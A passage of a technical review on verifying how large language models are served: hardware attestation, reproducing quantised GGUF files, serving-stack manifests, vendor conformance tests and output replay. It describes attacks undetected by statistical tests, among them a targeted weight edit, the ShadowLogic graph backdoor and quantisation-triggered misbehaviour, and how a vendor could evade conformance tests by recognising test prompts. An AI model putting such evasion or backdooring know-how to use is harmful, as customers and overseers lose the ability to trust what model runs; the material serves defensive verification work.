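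*Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding signs of Rowhammer to the attestation evidence. Its prototype, HammerWatch, collects the error reports that error-correcting memory sends to the operating system, and alerts from counters in DDR5 memory that track how often a program activates each row. It hashes each event into a TPM register as it happens. An attacker who takes over the operating system can stop new entries but can't remove the earlier ones, which already record the hammering that let them in.

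The attacker might instead write a clean log and have the TPM sign a matching hash. To prevent this, the verifier sends the machine a secret after each reboot. The machine hashes the secret into the register before recording any events, then deletes it. An attacker who gains access later doesn't know the secret, so they can't compute the register value that a clean log would produce.

Herrmann and colleagues simulated 10,000 benign and 10,000 malicious memory-access patterns, and the verifier classified all 20,000 correctly. But they generated both sets of patterns themselves and injected the memory errors with a software tool. The result shows that the protocol delivers the evidence intact, but it gives little reason to think the verifier could tell a real attack from failing memory, especially in data centres, where such faults are more common. Half of the design also cannot be deployed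 yet, because current hardware does not expose the row-counter alerts to software.

Knowing the schedule helps an attacker less here than with AttestLLM, because the register keeps a record between checks. An attacker can still hammer the memory just after a check and use the machine until the next one, or reboot it to clear the log. The researchers leave the reboot problem to separate tools that look for persistent malware. They measured less than half a second between the verifier's request and the reply, which they judged too short for a full Rowhammer attack.

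HammerWatch would not detect Eclypsium's method, because a DPU makes ordinary writes, with no flipped bits or repeated row accesses for the memory to report. It also does not monitor GPU memory, where a server usually keeps the weights. It offers almost no protection against a dishonest operator, who controls the operating system when the verifier's secret arrives and can copy the secret.

### WarpGuard: recording the path through the code

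When an attacker exploits a flaw in approved code, the relevant evidence is what the program did. Control-flow attestation records the order in which blocks of code run, and a verifier compares the record with a map of permitted jumps. *WarpGuard*, by Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of them at NVIDIA, extends this to programs that use a CPU and a GPU together.

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, too many to record individually. NVIDIA's GPUs group them into warps of 32 threads that normally execute the same instruction together, so WarpGuard has one thread record the path for its whole warp. If the threads take different branches, WarpGuard records each branch separately. It also logs each kernel launch, with a hash of the kernel, the place in the CPU program that launched it, and the number of threads. The verifier can then detect whether the program launched an altered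 kernel, or an approved kernel in the wrong place.

The researchers tested WarpGuard on a known attack in which oversized input overwrites a return address in GPU memory. The program jumped to a function that added 10 instead of one that added 1. Both functions were part of the approved kernel, so its hash did not change, but the jump between them was not on the map, so the verifier flagged it.

The slowdown rules out routine use on a busy language-model server. Lindenmeier and colleagues tested eight vision models, but no language models, on a small Jetson computer. Recording every block made inference 15.5 to 120 times slower, and recording only function entries made it 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. Most of the slowdown came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Hardware tracing adds less than 5% on CPUs, so similar hardware on a GPU might make the method practical,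 but they know of no public equivalent for NVIDIA's GPUs.

WarpGuard does not cover altered weights, because a model with tampered weights takes the same permitted paths through the same kernels and only multiplies by different numbers. The researchers also exclude malicious code injected into GPU memory, as well as kernels generated at run time, which some AI frameworks use. The prototype collects CPU records but does not verify them, and a person has to inspect the kernel launches. It identifies kernels with FNV-1a, a 64-bit hash that was not designed to resist deliberate collisions, so a deployed version would need a stronger one.

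WarpGuard records continuously, so there is no gap between recordings to exploit, but the records stay in a GPU memory buffer until the system sends them to the CPU in batches. An attacker who has hijacked a kernel and knows the schedule could act just after one batch is sent and corrupt the records of the attack before the next. The attacker would have to find the buffer first, and smaller batches would leave less time. Lindenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is probabilistic.

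### Placing the check beyond the attacker's reach

WarpGuard assumes that the operating system and the GPU driver can be trusted. This can be reasonable in a CVM, because the measured software includes the guest's operating system but not the host's. A program in the guest could rehash the weights whenever the customer sent an unpredictable challenge, and sign the result. This would detect changes that someone had made to the weights from outside the guest and left in place. However, an attacker who had broken into the guest could keep a clean copy of the weights for the program to hash.

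Alternatively, the check can run on separate hardware. NVIDIA recommends its BlueField DPUs for monitoring AI servers because a DPU has its own protected environment and keeps working if the host is compromised. Eclypsium's demonstration shows that an attacker who controls the DPU can use it to alter the host, so a customer who relies on such a monitor also needs attestation evidence for the DPU. Confidential mode would block both the attacker and any monitor that reads the server's memory. In that case, a customer who distrusts the operator should prefer confidential mode, because the operator runs the monitor and could ignore or suppress its alarms.

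## Signed weights and the quantised model that runs

Even on a server that nobody has tampered with, the hash of the running weights may not match anything the model's developer has signed. A developer who signs a model typically signs its full-precision weights, but many servers run a quantised copy, which stores the numbers in fewer bits to save memory and often comes from a third party. The copy has a different hash, so the developer's signature can't confirm that it came from the signed weights.

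The third party could sign the quantised copy too, but Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that this shows only who made it. A dishonest maker can validly sign a sabotaged file. Liu and Tsai therefore asked whether an outsider could repeat the quantisation from the original weights and get exactly the same file. They studied GGUF files, the format used by llama.cpp, an open-source inference engine that people mostly use to run models on their own machines.

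### What goes into a quantised file

Liu and Tsai describe the quantised file Q as the output of a transformation T with five inputs:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E).

- W is the full-precision weights.
- θ is the recipe, which sets a number format for each tensor (one of the arrays of numbers that make up the model).
- C is the calibration input, a table estimating how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text.
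- M is everything in the file besides weights, such as the tokenizer and chat template.
- E is the environment: the quantiser's release, the compiler that built it, the processor architecture and the floating-point settings.

The environment matters because of rounding. Most widely used GGUF formats store weights in blocks. Each weight becomes a small whole-number code, and multiplying the code by a scale shared across the block gives roughly the original weight. The quantiser searches for the scale that produces the least error. During the search, some builds multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each operation. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.0088 if rounded only at the end, but 0.01 if the product is first rounded to 5.61. Such a difference can lead the search to a different scale, which can also change the codes. For example,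 a weight of 0.3499 gets code 3 if the scale is 0.1000, but code 4 if it is 0.0999.

Liu and Tsai quantised one model on an Arm machine and an x86 machine, using the same llama.cpp release and other inputs. The two machines produced different files in three of the four formats tested, although each machine always reproduced its own result. When they told the compiler not to combine multiplication and addition into one operation, all four formats matched across the machines. They checked quality in one format, where the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) went from 10.744 to 10.750, a change within the margin of error. The compiler setting is not llama.cpp's default, and a proposal to adopt it was still open in September 2026.

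Current specifications don't require publishers to record enough for an outsider to repeat the quantisation. Sigstore's and NVIDIA's signing schemes cover hashes of the released files. An individual IETF draft also records a hash of the quantising tool, which identifies the program but isn't enough for a verifier to build an equivalent one on another platform. None of the specifications that Liu and Tsai examined requires the publisher to tie the calibration input to the file made with it, or to describe the compiler, architecture and floating-point settings.

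### Rebuilding the file from its source

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, excluding two that held no weights. For 148 of the remaining 198, an outsider could in principle obtain both the source weights and any calibration input. That count is generous because it accepts a parent model's weights as the source of a fine-tuned model. None of the 198 recorded the build environment, so none met the requirements for independent verification. This result reflects the file format more than the publishers, since GGUF has no field for the build environment.

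Trying to rebuild the files is a better test of whether verification is possible. Liu and Tsai chose four repositories of Qwen models whose publisher disclosed more than most, and tried to rebuild two files from each. Using only the model cards (the descriptions published with the models), they reproduced one of the eight files. When they also used the exact recipe, which they read from the header of each published file, they reproduced seven on the x86 machine. On the Arm machine they also had to turn off the combined arithmetic, and then reproduced five. In two of the Arm failures, only one tensor differed, and its numerical values were the same although its bytes were not.

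The file that failed on both machines came from an older llama.cpp release, which adapts its code to the processor it is compiled on. Liu and Tsai tried six builds and never found the publisher's environment. They also failed to recreate one model's calibration table from the same sample text. None of the table's 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but using the new table changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to supply the exact table and include its hash in a signed manifest. The hash identifies the table the publisher used but doesn't establish that the table is harmless.

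Accepting a file that is merely close to the verifier's own rebuild is risky, because an attacker can hide changes among the legitimate differences between builds. Liu and Tsai estimated that about two million small, evenly spread changes to a model with 1.5 billion parameters could pass as ordinary variation. A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. By slightly altering the numbers that represent one token, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected it. The attack worked on two of three prompts. These results are good evidence that a verifier should demand an exact match whenever the process allows one.

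### When someone has to attest the quantiser

Re-derivation needs a process that gives the same result on every rebuilder's machine. Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp's quantiser, which runs on the CPU. They warn that GPU methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may have no setting that makes results identical. Re-derivation also requires access to the source weights, so outsiders cannot use it to check a company's secret model.

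In these cases, the maker can run the quantiser inside a TEE. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with a TDX virtual machine and an H100 GPU. Software in the virtual machine hashes the source model, the tokenizer, the settings, the name of the method and the finished model, then binds the hashes into a quote along with evidence from the GPU. Quantising an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with AWQ took 813 seconds, compared with 774 in the same virtual machine without the measurements. The extra 39 seconds is needed only once per quantised model, so it is no obstacle.

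The customer learns that an approved quantiser turned one identified model into another, but has to trust the approver's judgement that the quantiser works correctly. Hashes of calibration data are optional in the scheme, and the quantisation test included none, so a customer who cares about that data should insist on its hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, so someone with a signing key stolen by the TEE.fail method could forge the certificate.

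Neither method helps if the original weights are malicious. Liu and Tsai cite an attack called Mind the Gap, in which a model behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves only after quantisation. An honest quantiser still produces the harmful file, and anyone who rebuilds it honestly gets an identical copy.

### What a quote must cover for one serving stack

Two servers can both report the digest of a quantised file that the verifier has traced back to the signed weights, and still differ in every other part of the serving stack. The examples below are invented.

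| Component | Server A | Server B | When the choice is made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine build | Release with a sampler bug | Repaired release | When someone builds the image |
| Compiled kernels | Attention kernel from the image | Kernel compiled on the spot, which adds numbers in another order | In the image, or after launch |
| Model code | Correct formula for word positions | Old formula with a wrong constant | In the image, or on download |
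| Tokenizer | Treats "2026" as one token | Splits it into four | In the image, or on download |
| Chat template | Includes the operator's instructions | Drops them | In the image, or on download |
| Quantisation settings | Uses the weights as stored | Rounds them further while loading | At engine start |
| Adapters | None | Small add-on trained for sales talk | At engine start, or later |
| Launch flags | Accepts 128,000 tokens of input | Cuts the input after 8,000 | At engine start |

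Adapters, small trained modules that an operator attaches to a model, are particularly easy to overlook. They can change the answers considerably without altering the base weights or their digest. Changes to model code can be just as easy to miss. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) inserted a backdoor into a model's computation graph, the stored description of its operations, without changing the weight checksum.

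A practical solution is a manifest that lists a digest or exact setting for each row of the table, with the weight digest as one entry among several. A measured startup program would assemble the manifest, hash it into one of the CVM's runtime registers, and only then let the engine accept requests. The customer would compare the entries with the approved ones.

*Caleta* (2026) describes a local wrapper around llama.cpp that does not start if the model file is missing or its digest is wrong. This protects an owner from loading the wrong file by accident. The check helps a remote customer only if a quote identifies the program that ran it, because a dishonest operator could remove the check.

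### Loaded at launch, compiled or downloaded later

As with the weights, the launch measurement covers the tokenizer and template only if the image contains them. If the engine downloads them after startup, measured software has to record them.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how a verifier can use the log of file paths and hashes that Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture keeps. The verifier checks the log against a register that the guest can't rewrite, then applies a policy to the log's entries. The policy might accept any of several approved versions of a library and reject a version with a known flaw. Without such a log, someone could replace a shared library in the execution environment while the application's own hash stayed the same.

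File logs can miss kernels, though, because an engine can compile one and send it straight to the GPU without creating a file that Linux would hash. They also miss flags typed on the command line. The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration, but not the kernels that the engine later gives it. An operator can close much of this gap by compiling kernels in advance and shipping them in the image, reading flags from a measured configuration file, and blocking downloads that the manifest doesn't list. Anything that still has to load later needs its own entry before the engine uses it.

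Arko and Asad include the operating system's boot parameters in the launch measurement because a parameter can turn off a security feature without changing the operating system's own file. An engine's flags should be measured too, since they can change a model's answers while the engine stays the same.

Putting everything in the image is simpler for the verifier, but every new tokenizer or adapter requires a new image. Loading files separately keeps the image stable but relies more on the manifest. Either choice is reasonable as long as the customer's policy covers the files.

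When several models share a virtual machine, even a complete manifest does not show which one produced a given answer. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by monitoring which code writes the output, but the prototype handles only small classifiers on a CPU.

### Certifying weights that nobody may see

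For a proprietary model, Imamura proposes that an open-source server inside a CVM hash the weights as it loads them. The server puts the digest in a runtime register, the file log or the quote's user-data field. The customer can trust the digest because the quote identifies the server program, and anyone can read its source to confirm that it hashes the weights it uses.

Hashing the weights takes noticeable time. In tests of the attested quantiser's framework, measuring an 8-billion-parameter model for a single answer took about 27 seconds, presumably nearly all of it spent hashing. The total time rose from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. For a session of 50 prompts, the procedure added only 29 seconds to 227. If a server hashes the weights once at startup, the added time is negligible, but the digest won't reveal a later change in memory.

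A digest of secret weights tells the customer little by itself, because there is no public copy to compare it with. Imamura's answer is to have a program called an attestable auditor test the weights and certify the result:

1. The developer gives the weights to the auditor, which runs in its own TEE. The auditor's source code or binary is public, so anyone can work out its measurement.
2. The auditor computes the weights' digest h and runs the tests set out in a public configuration, for example a benchmark of resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input).
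3. It obtains a quote whose user-data field contains a hash of h, the configuration and the result.
4. The customer checks the auditor's quote against its public measurement, then checks that the server's quote contains the same h.

The customer learns the model's score without seeing the weights. The method relies on the hardware, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics alone. Hardware is open to physical attacks such as TEE.fail, so Imamura recommends running the auditor on a neutral party's machines. Imamura only sketches the language-model case. The working prototype checks Python scripts for syntax errors and insecure code inside an SGX enclave.

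Imamura also warns that a developer can run many audits and publish only the favourable ones. Suppose a bad model has a 1 in 20 chance of passing a test with random prompts. A developer who runs the test 20 times has a

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance of getting at least one pass. The customer should therefore specify the test in advance, including how it chooses the prompts.

Even with an honest developer, the server may run the weights with a different engine, kernels, template or number format from the auditor's. The certificate and the server's quote would still contain the same h, although nobody had tested the implementation that answers the customer. Customers can rely on the score only if the auditor ran the same serving stack, or if separate evidence shows that the differences don't affect the result. The audit configuration should therefore list the components in the table, and the customer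 should compare that list with the server's manifest.

### Tying an engine to its source code

Similarly, a customer can't tell from the engine's digest which source code produced the binary. A reproducible build would settle this, but many builds aren't reproducible, since compilers may insert timestamps or process files in varying order.

Kettle, the system that Arko and Asad describe, instead runs the build inside a CVM. Before compiling, it checks each dependency against a pinned digest. Afterwards, it writes a provenance document that lists the source commit, the dependencies, the compiler and other build tools, and the digest of each output file. The user-data field of the CVM's quote then contains

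SHA-256(provenance document), nonce,

so the hardware's signature also covers the document. A customer checks that the quote comes from an approved release of Kettle, that the document matches the hash, and that the engine binary matches the digest in the document. None of this requires repeating the build, which makes it much more practical for a large engine.

Kettle's CVM protects the build from the host, but gives less protection from the project being built. A build script can run arbitrary code, and Arko and Asad have not yet added their planned sandbox between that code and the part of Kettle that records the results. They say the chain of evidence holds without the sandbox. That is reasonable for reviewed source code, but a malicious build script might be able to interfere with the record, so a customer should be more cautious about unreviewed code.

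Like any attestation, an attested build establishes the identity of the software but does not show that it is free of defects. Its record is still useful once someone finds a defect. If Anthropic had built its faulty sampler with Kettle, the provenance document would have recorded the commit containing the bug, and customers could have worked out which servers ran the affected build. An attested engine build also does not cover kernels that the engine compiles later on the server.

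### Reference values for each build

Any change to a binary gives it an unrelated hash, so a verifier can't check a new release against last month's reference value and allow for a small difference. Someone has to produce a new value from the new build, either by reproducing the build or by checking its provenance.

The same release can also need several launch values. Arko and Asad treat an approved Kettle release as a set of acceptable measurements, listed by platform and firmware level. If a language-model service supported two CPU platforms with three approved firmware versions each, one engine release would need up to six launch values. Monthly releases would need up to 72 a year, not counting separate sets of kernels for each type of GPU. Software can generate most of these values, so the number is manageable.

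Testing the builds is harder to automate, but it is necessary even when the weight digest hasn't changed, because a new engine build or set of kernels makes a different transformer implementation that the earlier tests did not cover. An operator should publish each reference value with a list of the tests that exact build has passed. If a release turns out to be faulty, its reference value has to come off the approved list.

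## Kimi and gpt-oss conformance tests: the same weights on different serving stacks

An operator can list the tests that a build has passed only if someone has written tests that expose faulty builds. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone may download and serve, is well placed to write them because it knows how the model should behave. A conformance test sends a fixed set of requests to a service and compares the answers with those of a reference service. It needs no other access to the server, so customers can run it too.

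The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them through its own API. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) says that Kimi K2's performance was "inconsistent across API vendors" and that customers had no easy way to check. According to Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6 in 2026, users kept reporting odd benchmark scores, many of which came from wrong sampling settings, such as the temperature. Moonshot then began enforcing the right settings on its own API, but on one benchmark it still saw a stark gap between its service and a third party's. Tests of other providers showed that such gaps were widespread.

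Moonshot competes with these providers, so it gains if customers distrust them. But its verifier is open source, so a provider that doubts a result can rerun the test.

### Agreement on when to call a tool

The first version of the verifier concentrates on tool calls, in which a model uses another program, such as a search engine. The model writes the call as structured text, and the serving stack has to extract it. *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, in the documentation for the open-source testing toolkit EvalScope, describes 2,000 public prompts, half of the full set. Each is a conversation with a list of tools the model may use. They average about 4,300 characters, and the longest has more than 36,000. The dataset also records how Moonshot's service responded to each prompt.

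The main score, F1, measures how well the vendor and Moonshot agree on when to call a tool. Let TP be the number of requests on which both services make a call, FP the number on which only the vendor does, and FN the number on which only Moonshot does. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP),

recall = TP / (TP + FN),

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Suppose Moonshot's service calls a tool on 5 of 10 requests, and a vendor's service calls one on 4 of those 5 and on 2 others. Precision is 4/6, recall is 4/5, and F1 is 8/11, or about 0.727. EvalScope gives 0.73 as the rough pass mark, so this vendor narrowly fails. The other score, schema accuracy, is the share of the vendor's calls whose arguments match the tool's declared format. If one of the six calls lacked a required argument, the vendor's schema accuracy would be 5/6, or about 83%.

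The pass mark is lenient, presumably because the model samples its tokens at random, so even Moonshot's own service would not perfectly match its earlier run. A vendor that never made an unwanted call could miss 42% of the expected ones and still pass. Neither score accounts for the content of a call, so a well-formed search for the wrong thing counts as a success.

### Repairing Kimi K2 on vLLM

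vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts how one engineer used the verifier to repair Kimi K2 on version 0.11.0 of the vLLM engine. Over about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's API made 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. The published model on vLLM made 248, of which 218 were valid. Its F1 could not have exceeded about 0.33, even if Moonshot's service had made every one of those calls too.

The biggest fault was in the interaction between the chat template and vLLM. A K2 prompt has to end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the template code adds this marker only if the engine passes it a certain option. K2's code accepted the option but did not list it as a parameter. As a security measure, vLLM passes only listed options, so it dropped this one without reporting an error. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead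 of answering. The engineer found the cause by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished text through a lower-level interface, which removed most of the failures. Moonshot fixed the fault by naming the option in the model's configuration file, and the engineer proposed changing vLLM to pass such options in future.

Another fault was in the template, although vLLM triggered it. If an earlier message contained a tool call and no text, vLLM converted the empty text into a list with one empty item. The template handled only plain text, so it copied the list into the prompt, including its brackets and field names. Moonshot rewrote the template to accept both forms.

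The remaining fault was in vLLM's parser, the code that extracts tool calls from the model's output. K2 is supposed to label a call in the form "functions.search:2", but it sometimes wrote "search:2", typically because the conversation contained labels in that style from another system. When the parser found no full stop in the label, it discarded a call that was otherwise valid. Moonshot's API prevents this by renaming old labels before passing them to the model. The engineer advised vendors to do the same and proposed a more tolerant parser.

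| | Moonshot's API | vLLM before the repair | vLLM after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls made | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Invalid calls | 0 | 30 | 318 |
| Valid calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |
| Schema accuracy | 100% | 88% | 76% |
| F1 | reference | at most about 0.33 | 0.836 |

The 1,007 comes from the write-up's results table, while its text gives 971. By either count, valid calls more than quadrupled. But schema accuracy fell, so the repair would have seemed to make the service worse to anyone who looked only at that score. The engineer found that the model now sometimes called tools the current request did not offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API blocks these calls with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the tokens the model can choose while it writes a call. vLLM had no equivalent. Moonshot's perfect score therefore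 depended on its whole serving stack, and a vendor could not reproduce it just by downloading the weights.

Moonshot's two fixes changed the template and the configuration but not the weights, so the weight digest stayed the same.

### The 2026 verifier

The verifier that Moonshot released with Kimi K2.6 covers more of the serving stack:

| Check | What it is meant to expose | Score of Moonshot's API |
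|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | Sampling settings that the service fails to enforce | – |
| OCRBench, reading text in images | A broken image pipeline | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision, questions about varied images | Faulty preparation of images | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | KV-cache bugs and quantisation losses in long answers | 98.4 |
| Tool calls | Calls at the wrong time or in the wrong format | reference |
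| SWE-bench, programming tasks | Failures during long agent tasks | – |

A service must pass the parameter check before the benchmarks begin. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, a correct service rejects every forbidden setting, accepts every default one and causes no connection errors. Moonshot has not released the SWE-bench test, because it depends on a separate sandbox.

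Moonshot AI promises a public leaderboard of vendors' results, which it hopes will push vendors to care more about accuracy. The scores it published with the verifier are all for its own API. A customer who wants to judge another service therefore has to run the tests or rely on what the vendor reports.

One such report, Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap*, shows that a good result does not rule out faults in the service. Fireworks, which sells access to open models, says its Kimi K2.5 service matched Moonshot's API across the verifier's results, but it also describes several faults it had to fix. The model occasionally produced an end-of-text token while still reasoning about a tool call, so the answer stopped before the call. An empty field in an earlier message could put the word "None" into the prompt. On launch day, an overloaded gateway returned empty answers marked as successful, so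 customers' programs did not try again. The verifier's tool-call test runs only with the model's thinking mode off, according to Fireworks, so it could not have found the end-of-text fault, which occurred while the model was thinking.

Fireworks also lets customers change the temperature, which Moonshot's check treats as fixed. A service that allows this would presumably fail the parameter check even if its engine worked correctly. To that extent, the check enforces Moonshot's preferences about how vendors should run the model, which a customer may reasonably disagree with.

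### gpt-oss on eleven services

OpenAI faced a similar problem when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* explains why existing engines might run them incorrectly. The models take conversations in a new format called harmony. They can call tools in the middle of their reasoning, so the service has to return that reasoning and accept it back with the tool's result. OpenAI also published most of the weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit number format that many engines needed new code to support.

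OpenAI's compatibility test sends a series of tool-calling requests to a service. It checks whether the model calls the right tool and whether the responses have the right structure. A service passes if it produces no invalid requests and scores above 90% on both pass@k and pass^k. The first is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second is the share on which all k succeed. If a service succeeds on 90% of attempts, then with k = 5

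pass@5 = 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999%,

pass^5 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

Such a service nearly always succeeds if it is given enough attempts, but it is too inconsistent to pass. A pass^5 above 90%, meaning that all five attempts succeed more than 90% of the time, requires a success rate of about 98% per attempt.

OpenAI describes the tool-calling test as largely a smoke test, a quick check for major faults, and uses benchmarks to measure the model's accuracy. Its scripts make 16 attempts at each AIME problem, 8 at each GPQA science question, and one at each HealthBench medical conversation. OpenAI says a developer whose scores are close to its own, and whose service passes the tool-calling test, "likely" has a correct implementation.

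Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services, compared providers of gpt-oss-120b, the larger model. It ran the 2025 AIME 32 times on each service with the reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores on two dates:

| Service | 15 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
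| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

A Microsoft employee explained that Azure scored low because it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so the model ran at medium effort when customers asked for high. Its answers could still be well formed and call the right tool, so the service would probably have passed OpenAI's compatibility test. The mathematics benchmark revealed the fault, and updating vLLM fixed it.

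The other differences are harder to interpret. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, so it was not really serving the same weights. The AIME has 30 problems, so Amazon's fall from 83.3% to 80.0% is a difference of one problem and may be due to chance. But by the second date Amazon was four problems behind the leading group, and Willison had found no explanation for Amazon's score.

### Three faults at Anthropic

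Even a developer that serves its own model can miss such faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, sells it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic reports that the token-selection bug Karvonen and colleagues describe was two separate faults.

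| Fault | Where it occurred | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Router sent ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens | Anthropic's API, with far fewer cases on Bedrock and Vertex AI | From 5 August; fix deployed on 4 September and fully rolled out by 18 September |
| Misconfiguration gave high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer | TPU servers of Anthropic's API | 25–28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1; until 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
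| Compiler bug sometimes removed the likeliest token | TPU servers of Anthropic's API; confirmed for Haiku 3.5, possible for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5; until 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected more than others because the router tended to keep sending a user's later messages to the same wrong server.

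The missing-token bug dates back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. This happened because parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones. As a simplified example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.501. The 16-bit format that Anthropic used cannot represent this value and rounds it to 0.5. If one step calculates the highest probability as 0.501 in 32 bits, and the next step searches the 16-bit values for a token with at least that probability, it finds none.

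In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which exposed a different bug. To save time, the TPUs used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and the compiler sometimes translated it into code that returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. The code gave correct results on a CPU, so a test there would have missed the bug. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

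Anthropic normally tests a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases it to a small group first. The benchmarks did not show the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from looking at most of the affected conversations. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

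A rough calculation shows how easily a benchmark can miss a fault that affects few requests. Take a test of 30 problems, run 32 times, which gives 960 answers. If 93.3% of them are right and each answer is treated as independent, the standard error of the score is

√(0.933 × 0.067 / 960) ≈ 0.8 percentage points.

A fault that ruined 0.8% of the answers would lower the score by about 0.7 points, less than this random error. The routing fault in early August was at most that harmful, since a misrouted request got a worse answer but not necessarily a wrong one. By the end of the month a benchmark could have detected the fault, but only if it had run on the live service, where requests were being misrouted. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It has also developed more sensitive evaluations and added a test for unexpected characters.

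### Test prompts that a host can recognise

The repairs to vLLM and Azure are good evidence that conformance tests find accidental errors, and that vendors fix them once they know. The tests protect much less against a vendor that wants to cheat, for instance by serving a cheaper model. Such a vendor could hash the verifier's 2,000 public prompts, check each incoming request against the hashes, and send any match to a correct deployment. It could even do without a correct deployment by returning Moonshot's answers, which are included in the dataset.

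Moonshot's unpublished prompts help at first, but once Moonshot has used them, a vendor can read them in its logs. A customer can do better by writing prompts that resemble their ordinary work and sending them from an ordinary account at irregular times. The customer also needs reference answers from a service they trust and enough requests to distinguish a real difference from chance. Replaying answers token by token on a trusted reference, as DiFR does, gets more information from each request.

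Attestation can also make it harder to cheat on conformance tests. If a quote covers the whole serving stack and the CVM keeps the operator from reading prompts, the operator can't pick out test requests by their content. The verifier can also require that the machines answering tests and customers report the same approved build. Combining attestation with conformance tests gives the customer better evidence than either method alone, but it still depends on hardware that the operator can't break into.

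### How long a pass lasts

A pass applies only to the serving stack that the vendor was running on the day of the test. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) makes this limit clear by labeling its results as a one-time snapshot of version 1.2.0 of NVIDIA's own serving software, generated on 5 June 2026. It also counts errors in the parser and the serving software separately from errors in the engine or the model, so a developer knows which component to retest after a fix.

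How much retesting a new model needs depends on how much it differs from the previous one. Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi K2.6*, says the model has the same architecture as K2.5 and that vendors can reuse their deployment method. It recommends three engines and points to the verifier for checking the result. Kimi K3 is a much bigger change, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a different kind of stored state in place of much of the usual KV cache (vLLM, 2026), so an engine's success with K2.6 is little evidence that its K3 code is correct. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed 11 services offering K3 in late October. Databricks listed a context window of 205,000 tokens, while several others listed a million.

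Moonshot needed about 15 hours to run the full 2026 verifier on two servers with eight GPUs each. An operator with 96 combinations of engine, kernels, GPU, number format and model would need

96 × 15 = 1,440 hours,

or 60 days, to test them one after another at that speed. Large operators could run the tests in parallel, but few would repeat all of them after every engine release. A sensible compromise is to run the parameter and tool-call checks on every release, and the long benchmarks whenever the kernels, number format or hardware change. Anthropic's load-balancing change would have slipped through even this schedule, because it altered no engine, kernel or model. An operator therefore also needs to keep sending test requests through the same router that its customers use.

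## DiFR: replaying outputs on a trusted reference

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", checks answers that a vendor has already given. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through its own trusted copy of the model and measures how far the two computations disagree. A vendor can recognise a published test prompt, but it can't tell which ordinary answers somebody will check later. Karvonen and colleagues published two versions in November 2025. Token-DiFR uses only the text of the answer, while Activation-DiFR uses a small record of the model's internal numbers. Both require the model's weights, so a customer can check an open-weight model, but only the developer can check a closed one.

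### Scoring a token against the reference

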